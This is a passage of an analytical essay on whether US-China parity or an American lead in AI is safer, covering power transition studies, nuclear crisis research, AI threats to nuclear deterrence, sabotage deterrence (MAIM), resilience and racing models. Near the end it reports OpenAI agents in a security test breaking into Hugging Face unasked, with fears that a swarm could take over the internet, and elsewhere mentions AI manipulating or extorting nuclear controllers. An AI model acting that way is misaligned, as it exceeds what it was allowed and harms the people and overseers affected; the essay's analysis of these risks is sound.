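If overtaking made no difference, all five warring pairs would fall among the ten overtaking pairs only about once in 60 tries. However, the five cases are not independent, because several pairs can fight in the same world war. If there were really three independent wars, chance alone would produce the same pattern about one time in ten. The table is therefore suggestive at best, and it provides no more evidence against stable equality than against inequality, since no pair in either group went to war.

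Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars make up their losses in less than two decades and end up about where they would have been without a war. Germany lost in 1918 and was fighting Britain and France again 21 years later. Anyone who hopes to settle a rivalry by winning once has to explain why the loser won't recover. Believers in a decisive AI lead answer that the winner will use its AI to prevent a recovery.

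Great powers are few, so other researchers looked at more countries. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, examined every pair of states from 1816 to 1965. Wars began in fewer than a hundred of his about 200,000 observations, each of which covered one pair in one year. He tested seven conditions that might make war more likely, including rough equality of power, and most of them did when tested separately. When he tested them together, being neighbours mattered most, followed by having no alliance, no advanced economy and no democracy. The absence of "overwhelming preponderance" ranked fifth of the six conditions he listed as making a pair war-prone, ahead only of the presence of a major power. He concluded that idealists might have a better recipe for peace than realists, who rely on the distribution of power.

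Bremer counted preponderance as overwhelming only if one state had at least ten times the other's capabilities, so he put two countries at five to one in the same category as two exact equals. His result therefore provides little evidence that a modest advantage reduces fighting. If an AI lead of a few months changed national power only in proportion to its size, the United States and China would be in the same category with or without it.

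A count of wars can also understate the harm of preponderance, because it leaves out cases where the weaker state gives in without fighting. In June 1940 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet ultimatums without a fight and lost their independence. An American lead large enough to make China give way on everything might prevent a war in the same way.

### Discontent and uncertainty

Bremer did not consider whether the weaker state wanted to change anything. In *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War*, Lemke and Werner (1996) treated parity as the opportunity for war and dissatisfaction as the willingness to start one. They could not measure dissatisfaction directly, so they used unusually fast military build-ups by the challenger as a sign of it. They reported strong support for the theory among major powers and a smaller set of minor ones.

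Their measure of discontent is flawed because a frightened country also arms quickly, and so does one that has already decided on war for some other reason. In AI, it would be even harder to tell discontent from fear or ordinary commerce. A Chinese company might build a large data centre because its government wants to overturn the American order, or because the company wants to sell more advertising.

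Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, offered a different reason why equals might fight, one that doesn't require either side to be especially discontented. In his model, a challenger makes a demand and the defender accepts it or fights. If the challenger knew exactly how much the defender would give up to avoid a war, it would ask for that much and get it. But the challenger has to guess, and war happens when it asks for too much.

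Suppose war would cost each side 10 percent of a disputed territory's value, and the challenger thinks the defender's chance of winning is equally likely to be 35 or 65 percent. The challenger can safely demand 45 percent of the territory, because even the stronger kind of defender would rather concede that than fight. If it demands 75 percent, the weaker kind gives in and the stronger kind fights, leaving the challenger with an expected 25 percent. The bolder demand averages 50 percent, so the challenger prefers it, even though it leads to war half the time. Now suppose the challenger can narrow its estimate of the defender's chance to either 45 or 55 percent. The safe demand rises to 55 percent while a bolder one still averages 50, so the challenger makes the safe demand and avoids war.

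The two sides are equally matched on average in both versions, but the challenger's uncertainty leads to war only in the first. Reed found that uncertainty is greatest near parity, and that this makes militarised conflict more likely. A country with a tenth of its rival's strength has little doubt about who would win. If Reed is right, AI parity will be safer the better each government can judge the other's systems. This weakens the case for parity if AI capability is as hard to measure as Rendall and colleagues expect.

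### What counts as power

All these findings depend on how researchers measured power. Organski and Kugler used national output. Bremer used the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The index does not include computing, and it gives higher scores to countries with large populations and high steel production.

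China overtook the United States on this index in the mid-1990s, when its navy would have struggled to cross the Taiwan Strait against American opposition. It overtook in the mid-2010s on national output adjusted for local prices, and it still has not done so on output at market exchange rates. A researcher testing power transition theory could therefore count the same thirty years as a peaceful overtaking or as a long period of American dominance. Total output can also mislead, since China had a much larger economy than Britain in 1839 and still lost the Opium War.

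Distance also matters, because a country's power declines as it is used farther from home. Researchers call this the loss-of-strength gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) gives neglect of this gradient as one reason scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance causes more disputes. The United States may be much stronger than China overall but only about equal to it near Taiwan. An AI system that attacks computer networks would lose little strength across the Pacific, but drones directed by AI would still have to be transported there.

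### Who gets their way in a nuclear crisis

A state can also gain from superiority without fighting, if its rival backs down. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two studies of whether nuclear weapons help a state make a rival back down, and their conclusions seemed to conflict.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, started from Schelling's picture of a crisis, in which two governments raise a shared risk of disaster until one gives in. If nuclear war would be 20 times as bad for a leader as winning the dispute would be good, he should accept a risk of up to about 5 percent. If his rival's larger arsenal would make war 40 times as bad, he should stop at about 2.5 percent. The side with more weapons can therefore hold out longer, even though neither could call a nuclear war a success.

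Kroenig's data cover 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear powers. The side with nuclear superiority won in 54 percent of its cases and the inferior side in 15 percent. The relationship held when he allowed for conventional strength and for which states get into crises. This result goes against Jervis's theory.

The 52 observations are 26 pairs, each counted once from either side, and several pairs come from the same crisis. The superior side was often the United States, which had allies and wealth as well as warheads. With only twenty crises, statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of warheads from the effects of allies and wealth.

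In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence", meaning that they are ill-suited to forcing another state to change its behaviour. They argued that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons ruin the territory they are used on, and using them to win a minor dispute would disgrace the state that did so. Of more than 200 military threats made from 1918 to 2001, about a fifth of those by nuclear states succeeded, compared with about a third of those by other states. Nuclear states may have made harder demands, so the difference does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but there is little evidence here that they help.

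In a debate on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, Kroenig objected that the two studies use different variables to explain different outcomes. He compared nuclear states with each other and asked whether a bigger arsenal helped. Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compared states that had nuclear weapons with those that didn't. Kroenig counted a state as winning if it achieved its aims in the crisis, which might include keeping what it already had. In 1973, for example, the United States put its forces on alert to discourage the Soviet Union from sending troops to the Middle East, and none came. Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for the target to change something, and at whether the target complied. Both studies can be right if superiority helps a state stand firm against another nuclear power but doesn't help it take things from other states.

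Both share a deeper problem. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that leaders consider the balance of forces before deciding whether to enter a crisis. A weak state with little at stake concedes early or never makes a challenge. The states that remain as a crisis escalates tend to have similar combinations of strength and commitment. Researchers who compare only these states may find that superiority has little effect, even if it has already deterred the others.

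Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, attribute the conflicting findings partly to differences among crises. Crises vary in whether they tempt a leader to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control escalation, so a researcher who averages them together will get an answer that depends on which ones he includes. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, replied to the 2013 studies by emphasizing whether forces can survive an attack, which is closer to Wohlstetter's view of what matters.

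Superiority may affect how a crisis ends even if it doesn't prevent the crisis. In 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards although the Soviet Union had vastly more nuclear weapons. After months of Soviet hints at a nuclear strike, China agreed to talks. Similarly, a lead in AI might help the United States in a confrontation over Taiwan but fail to prevent it.

### Applying this to AI

Most of the pairs of states in the war statistics could fight without risking national destruction, since more than one country had nuclear weapons in only the last sixteen or so of the 150 years Bremer studied. The statistics therefore probably exaggerate the danger of parity between the United States and China, as long as both can still retaliate.

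This is hard to check against the years since 1945. In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) counts no great-power war in that time, the longest such peace in 500 years. That count depends on excluding the Korean War, in which China attacked American forces in 1950 despite having no nuclear weapons and a far smaller economy. Nuclear deterrence may explain the peace, but Organski and Kugler denied that nuclear arsenals had changed the structure of world power. They also thought that states in nuclear confrontations did not behave as deterrence theory predicts. They could point out that the Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of the American one, so the Soviet Union never reached parity in the sense that mattered to them.

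The Cold War thus combined rough parity in warheads with a large American advantage in nearly everything else, and nobody can test what either would have done alone. This makes it a weaker precedent for AI parity than it seems. Parity in AI would resemble parity in warheads if AI matters mainly as a weapon, but if AI mainly drives economic growth, parity would give up the advantage that power transition theorists credit with keeping the peace. That is a respectable argument for an American lead, but it supports a large and lasting one and doesn't include a safe way to get there.

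The speed of change in AI is another reason for caution. If a challenger with 80 percent of the leader's output grows two percentage points faster each year, it takes about eleven years to catch up and another eleven to get 25 percent ahead, which gives diplomats time to settle some disputes. An AI company can take the lead with one new model and lose it within months. Such small reversals are probably harmless because they barely change national power, but the statistics include no large shifts that took only a year.

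How parity comes about may therefore matter more than parity itself. Two countries that stay within a few months of each other in AI for a decade resemble Organski and Kugler's six equal pairs that never fought. A China that starts well behind and rapidly overtakes the United States is closer to the pairs that fought. An American sprint for a decisive lead would also shift power quickly, and in formal models of such shifts, the moment of exact equality has no special importance.

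Power transition theory also implies that a leading state can make being overtaken safer by giving the challenger less to resent. Between 1896 and 1903, Britain gave way to the United States over the borders of Venezuela and Alaska and control of a Central American canal, none of which it considered worth a war. China's corresponding demand is for Taiwan, which has 23 million people and the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

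## What could deter a state with much better AI

If China or the United States fell far behind in AI, it would rely first on its nuclear weapons, which can already destroy the other's cities. Those weapons would protect it only as long as the leader's AI could not find them, shoot them down or stop the order to fire. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to act earlier, by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project before it produces a decisive advantage. Several RAND researchers would prefer to make each country so hard to cripple that nobody gains by trying. Whether the weaker country also needs AI as good as the leader's depends on which of these deterrents would work.

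### What nuclear weapons still protect

In one of the five papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability between nuclear powers. He points to North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small could not have held off a determined great power without a strong ally. North Korea now can, even though the United States has thousands more warheads. American pressure has also not stopped North Korea's weapons programme.

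Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger man can win even if he cares less about the prize. He compares the kind of nuclear crisis Schelling described to an auction in which the bids are risks of war, so how much each side cares matters more. Superb AI would strengthen a country's military and might pay for ten times as many drones, but it would not make Americans care more than Beijing does about who governs Taiwan.

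Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can hardly make it do anything it strongly opposes. If a thousandfold advantage gives them so little leverage, an AI boom that doubled or tripled American output would not let Washington dictate to Beijing.

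Fearon sees limits to what nuclear weapons can deter. He thinks AI could help a country seize or hold territory that its rival does not regard as vital, and he worries that better targeting would help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nor can a government plausibly threaten nuclear war over many ordinary losses, such as losing export markets to a rival whose companies make better medicines. A large AI gap could therefore do a country considerable harm even if nobody could invade it.

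### Finding the weapons

To disarm a nuclear rival, a country has to destroy the weapons before launch, intercept them in flight or keep the order to fire from getting through. AI might help with each.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar, so hunters depend mostly on sound, which the sea distorts and other noise drowns out. Winter-Levy says modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint traces from many types of sensors and notice patterns that people miss. But the hunter would have to locate every submarine at once, since any one it missed might carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also use decoys, interfere with the sensors and keep its submarines close to home, where it can guard them. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines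 to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

A forecast in calendar years depends on how fast research moves. The US Navy expects its new Columbia-class submarines to serve into the 2080s. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, an adversary would have the detection methods of the 2080s in about six years. The Navy would have barely begun to use the boats by then. Fearon would reply that new methods still need factories, trained crews and thousands of small decisions before they become working forces. That is a good reason to expect a delay, but it gives submarine designers no way to estimate its length.

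Mobile missile launchers, which China and Russia drive from one hiding place to another, look more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and AI is good at tasks like searching it for a truck of known shape. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search. But an army can defend the launchers with cheap, old-fashioned methods that need no AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

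Edward Geist of RAND thinks AI may even favour the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view that AI could improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine". He also argues that even the most advanced computer may be unable to combine so much doubtful sensor data. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far, and Fearon's argument does not depend on Geist's view.

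Fearon relies more on the fact that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, in which thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right the first time. If a plan has a hundred independent steps that each work 99 times in 100, they all work only about 37 percent of the time. An attacker can allow for failures by aiming several weapons at each target, so the real odds might be better, but nobody could calculate them with much confidence. AI mastered chess by playing millions of games, but it would have only one attempt at a disarming strike. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported, with complete certainty, the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust the report enough to risk losing American cities if it was wrong.

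### Stopping the missiles or the order

A missile defence has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could speed up several of these tasks. But Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's. Decoys cost much less than interceptors. A country that doubted its missiles would get through could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, as Russia hopes to do with Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon thinks Russia developed it partly because of American work on missile defence.

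Interference with command systems is harder to judge, because governments keep the details secret and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear deterrent. The American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, some old enough to have undiscovered flaws. Still, he expects an intrusion to give an attacker extra time at most. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, and each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if the government is destroyed. Fearon adds that a government can keep its most important systems off outside networks, and that any disruption would be temporary unless the attacker also destroyed the weapons.

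His one exception is AI that could manipulate or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. He does not know what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

### The case that a lead could disarm a rival

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the best argument that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence. He contends that nuclear arsenals are safe because countries have found it too expensive to build everything a disarming strike would need, not because any law of physics protects them. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the leader's military hardware costs to a tenth, while the laggard still paid the old prices. The leader could then afford satellites that watch the whole ocean, underwater drones that follow each submarine, and tens of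 thousands of interceptors in orbit.

He illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender wins.

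In that example, however, the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. The tenfold saving Pimpale forecasts would only bring its price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the side firing missiles could still add cheap decoys. His evidence comes from two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on overheads such as legal and sales staff. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall by a half to two-thirds. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives one promising case, a navigation sensor for satellites that can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand, but not every rocket part has such a large gap between its price and the cost of its components.

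A country with a large enough economy might be able to defend itself even if its interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so the United States could still build enough interceptors if voters would pay for them. Cost matters more against China, whose economy is much closer in size to America's.

The leading state could also combine several imperfect measures. If a first strike destroyed 97 percent of China's roughly 600 warheads, 18 would be left, and defences that stopped nine in ten of those would let about two through. Most academic specialists think, as Jervis did, that reducing the damage in this way makes little difference. American policy, however, has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The academics are probably right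 in peacetime, but in a crisis a president who thought war was coming anyway might care a great deal about the difference, and Chinese leaders would know that.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm every rival at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Fearon gives good reasons to think that no country will be sure of having this ability, but he does not show that a rival will feel safe. China would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond. But Winter-Levy points out that China might not find out if American AI became much better at reading satellite pictures the United States already takes. Because Chinese planners could not observe this capability, they would have to assume the worst about it.

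A state behind in AI could respond with more warheads, more decoys and faster missile trucks, or by letting lower-ranking officers launch if they lost contact with the capital. These measures would probably preserve its deterrent, but some would make an accidental launch more likely. Fearon and Winter-Levy both expect this sort of competition, and neither finds it reassuring. If the state could not afford to keep up, Pimpale thinks it might try to hold back the leader's AI before the gap became overwhelming, or ask for a treaty, which the leader would have little reason to sign.

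### Threatening the AI project

MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, is a plan to hold back the leading state's AI by threatening to sabotage it. The plan is based on the view that no great power would stand by while a rival built a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, predicts that such threats will become normal and urges the United States to prepare for this. It also describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage", so it is not asking Americans to accept parity.

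Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has examined the argument most carefully. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and reduces the argument to three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
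3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent. Given the first, he gives the second about 60 percent, and given both, he gives the third about 60 percent. That makes about one chance in four that MAIM will slow American AI by six months or more. If he had guessed 80 percent for each, the chance would be slightly better than even, and at 50 percent each it would be one in eight. He notes that the premises affect one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back.

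**China's expectations.** Delaney defines losing nearly all its power as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. Wildeford's summary of the MAIM argument, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, begins with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. Delaney's version requires only that Chinese leaders believe something like this. They might, if they saw AI rapidly improving itself in American laboratories. But many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will ever lead to superintelligence, and even good spies who can report what a laboratory has built may not know how it will affect the world.

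Chinese leaders might also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them whatever AI the United States builds. The stronger Fearon's argument is, the less reason China has to carry out the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Delaney lists nuclear deterrence as the main objection to the first premise, though he notes that an uncontrolled AI might threaten China even if the American government could not.

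If Chinese leaders feared a decisive American advantage, the commitment problem would give them a strong motive to act early. But an attack might lead to war, and it would be unnecessary if China could copy American advances quickly. Delaney points out that Russia may have a stronger motive than China, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, were among the first to assess MAIM, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, a doubt shared by AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). They see no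 obvious point in the development of AI at which a country ought to attack. A state that reached superintelligence first could presumably prevent an attack, so MAIM would reward secrecy and speed, and they fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Delaney collects several answers. The chips that train advanced AI are concentrated in a few places, so a saboteur could cause a long delay without hitting hundreds of targets. A vague threat can also deter. NATO countries have never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. China could start with mild interference and increase it gradually, which would show the Americans where the limit lay and leave time to negotiate.

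The NATO comparison is limited because nobody can see an AI system cross the threshold that matters the way they can see an aircraft cross a border. Gradual escalation also has a drawback. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller observes that attacks small enough to conceal or deny may also do little damage. A threat that Washington would believe may therefore be too mild to slow American AI much, while carrying out one severe enough to stop it would mean starting a war.

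**America's response.** The American public has shown little interest in dominating the world through AI and wants to avoid a nuclear war, so a president might well negotiate. China could make this easier by offering to slow its own AI too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and suggests that shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. But hawks in Washington might call any concession surrender. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

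The United States could threaten to retaliate against China's own AI industry, but Mueller doubts that this would work. A country that is behind may willingly sacrifice its weaker AI programme to cripple the stronger one. The United States would need to threaten something worse, which would bring both countries closer to a general war.

China's nuclear weapons are probably what would restrain the United States at that point. MAIM is therefore most plausible while Chinese leaders still trust their arsenal but expect American AI to defeat it soon. They have less reason for sabotage if they expect the arsenal to keep working, and if it has already stopped working, sabotage could bring a response they cannot survive.

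Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it would be good. People who think only a long pause can make AI safe might accept some risk of war to get one, while those who think alignment is easy, or who fear nuclear winter more than American dominance, would not. Delaney does not choose between these views, and doing so seems to require settling much of the wider debate about AI.

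### Why MAIM reverses the Cold War

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual term for the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because MAD discouraged a first strike, while under MAIM each side threatens one if the other makes too much progress.

This matters most when information is poor. In 1979 American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack. American officers had time to check the report against other sensors, partly because enough submarines would survive for the United States to retaliate even if the attack was real. A Chinese leader who received a doubtful report that American AI had begun to improve itself could not wait as calmly, because by the time he was sure, it might be too late to respond.

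Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in a later paper. According to Delaney, they conceded that the analogy with MAD was loose but said their argument did not depend on it. That is fair, since a deterrent can work without resembling an older one. But they then cannot use the Cold War's long peace as evidence for MAIM, so the case for it rests only on its own premises.

### Making an attack pointless

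Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no country gets a single chance to dominate the rest. Even a highly capable AI may need years to test a drug or build a factory. Mazarr worries less about sudden conquest than about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen or a system escaping its makers' control. Attacking a rival's data centres would not prevent most of these, but vaccines, secure power grids and well-practised emergency services might limit the damage.

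Mazarr therefore puts resilience at the centre of his plan. The government would help the AI industry disperse its facilities, protect them and keep spare capacity. It would also prepare the whole country to keep working through a disruption. An attacker should expect to fail and to face retaliation. Mazarr wants to preserve many ways to retaliate, and he compares this to the guaranteed retaliation that kept the nuclear peace.

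Frelinger and Mueller also take their model from the Cold War. Their plan, AGI Rideout, takes its name from the nuclear planners' idea of "riding out" an attack, meaning that a country could absorb it before deciding how to respond. They fear an all-out race in which each government believes that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, so their plan relies less than Mazarr's on gradual progress. But the defences they want against an adversary's AI weapons would be hard to build in time if the weapons improved within a few months.

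Resilience is attractive because, unlike nuclear weapons or sabotage, it threatens hardly anyone. A spare data centre or a better-protected power grid cannot be used to attack China. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI, which may appeal more to American officials than talk of restraint.

Protection is also expensive. Mueller notes that a country pays for protection whether or not anyone attacks, but pays for a threat mostly when it has to carry the threat out. Duplicate facilities and strict security slow down the AI work they protect. An AI industry has many weak points, including chip factories, power stations and researchers, and an attacker can choose whichever the government left exposed. Some attacks are so cheap that a rival might try them even with little hope of success.

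Chinese leaders may find American resilience more threatening than American leaders expect. Delaney lists protected data centres among the measures that suit people who want the United States to race ahead despite Chinese threats. If Chinese leaders regarded sabotage as their last chance to stop an American bid for dominance, protecting the data centres would remove that chance. Critics of missile defence made a similar objection during the Cold War, arguing that defences are most useful to a country that plans to attack. The objection is weaker if China trusts its nuclear weapons, because even an American AI that was safe from sabotage could not stop submarines it was unable to find.

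MAIM also conflicts directly with resilience, because it works only if each country's AI stays exposed to sabotage by the other. Delaney suggests that its supporters might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and less than the highest level of cybersecurity. Mueller thinks it would be hard to keep American AI vulnerable on purpose, because the industry is large, has a lot of duplication and is mostly privately owned. Shareholders would be reluctant to leave it open to Chinese sabotage.

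Resilience doesn't stop a rival from getting further ahead. A country could protect every data centre and power line it owned and still find after ten years that its rival had far better weapons and a much larger economy. The country would be hard to cripple but would have no new way to deter the rival. Resilience also doesn't give the developers of a dangerous system more control over it, and a heavily protected data centre might be harder for anyone to shut down in an emergency.

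### How good the weaker side's AI has to be

LawAI, a research institute, describes two possibilities in a commentary. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. Having the superior AI may still be much better once the contest is over, as someone who wants a decisive lead could argue, but the leader has to get through the dangerous period first.

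If nuclear arsenals can survive an attack, China can tolerate a large gap in AI, and so could the United States if it fell behind. Most of what protects a nuclear force, such as quiet submarines, decoys and sealed orders, works without frontier AI. An American government that accepted this would have less to fear from a Chinese lead and less to gain from an American one. It would still want good AI for conventional defence, especially around Taiwan, but it would not need to match every Chinese model to survive.

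MAIM does not require parity either. A country needs only enough access and willingness to disrupt its rival's project, which is why Delaney thinks Russia might attempt it. If the threat worked, it would tend to produce parity by holding the leader back. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to maintain parity in AI as well as resilience. He values parity partly because a country that knows it is keeping up is more confident and less likely to panic.

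If AI does make nuclear forces easy to destroy, giving both countries equally good models could make matters worse, since each might then be able to disarm the other. Parity would help only if the same AI were better at hiding weapons than at finding them. Winter-Levy gives some reason to hope it would be, since China could use undersea sensors to guard its own submarines as well as to look for American ones. Geist's view of deception also supports this hope, though neither argument is proof.

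A gap in AI is most likely to matter on its own in computer networks. A country with poor AI can still hang nets over its missile trucks, but it may not find the flaws in its own command system before a rival with better AI does. Fearon expects that AI good enough to break into networks would also be good at repairing them, so attack and defense might roughly balance between two countries with equal systems. He is much less confident about what happens when only one country has such AI.

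## How a close race affects safety

The strongest safety argument against parity is that only the leading country can take time for caution without falling behind. An American company a year ahead of every Chinese rival can test a new model for six months and still release it first. If the two countries are level, six months of testing puts China ahead, and an American government that fears a Chinese victory will want to skip the tests.

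Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the industry's version of the argument. He thinks AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps to build its successors. That July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He believes that gaining "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and using it for alignment research, would greatly reduce the danger, though he does not want to halt development. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling an advanced model from the primitive ones of the time.

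If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the American lead shrinks. Amodei wants to protect that lead with chip controls and by stopping Chinese companies from copying American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*.

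### A lead as a budget for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a formal model. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with 70 percent probability and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

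Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the next by Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can get almost s − Δ by cutting corners, or s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. The leader can add precautions until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

s = Δ/e

If the lead is larger than e, the leader takes every precaution.

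With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Doubling the lead would raise it to 0.8. If the top two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of zero, which counts strongly against parity because the winner then takes no precautions and a disaster is certain.

Extra competitors also raise the risk of disaster, because they shrink the average lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the better of two teams leads by 0.2 on average and the risk is 80 percent. With five teams, the average lead is 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent. These percentages are not forecasts. They are high because the example gives skill little weight relative to corner-cutting, and the risk falls as skill gets more weight.

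Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing teams' capabilities can increase the danger. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and capability varies from 0 to 2, which makes skill matter more. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both take full precautions. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions. If both teams know everything, the risk is about 42 percent, because both reduce their precautions when they know they are close.

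*Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies this result by noting that learning a rival's capability can also calm a race. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, but rivals at parity would learn that they are close. This complicates the case for the United States and China being open about their progress. Reed's theory of war implies that equals are less likely to fight if they can judge each other's strength accurately, but the same knowledge might make them more careless in a race to build AI.

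### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when a country would choose to race. In its model, two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by taking resources away from safety. One country reaches AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

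A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Accelerating pays whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose the slower country wins 30 percent of the time (x = 0.3), second place is worth 20, and the shared cost is 10. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two possible values of first place.

| What the two countries do | First place worth 100 | First place worth 60 |
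|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 40 |
| It races, its rival is cautious | 66 | 38 |
| It is cautious, its rival races | 34 | 22 |
| Both race | 50 | 30 |

When first place is worth 100, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 80 = 16, which exceeds the loss of 10. A country does better by racing whether its rival is cautious (66 instead of 60) or also races (50 instead of 34). Both therefore race and get 50 each, although they would have received 60 each if both had been cautious, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

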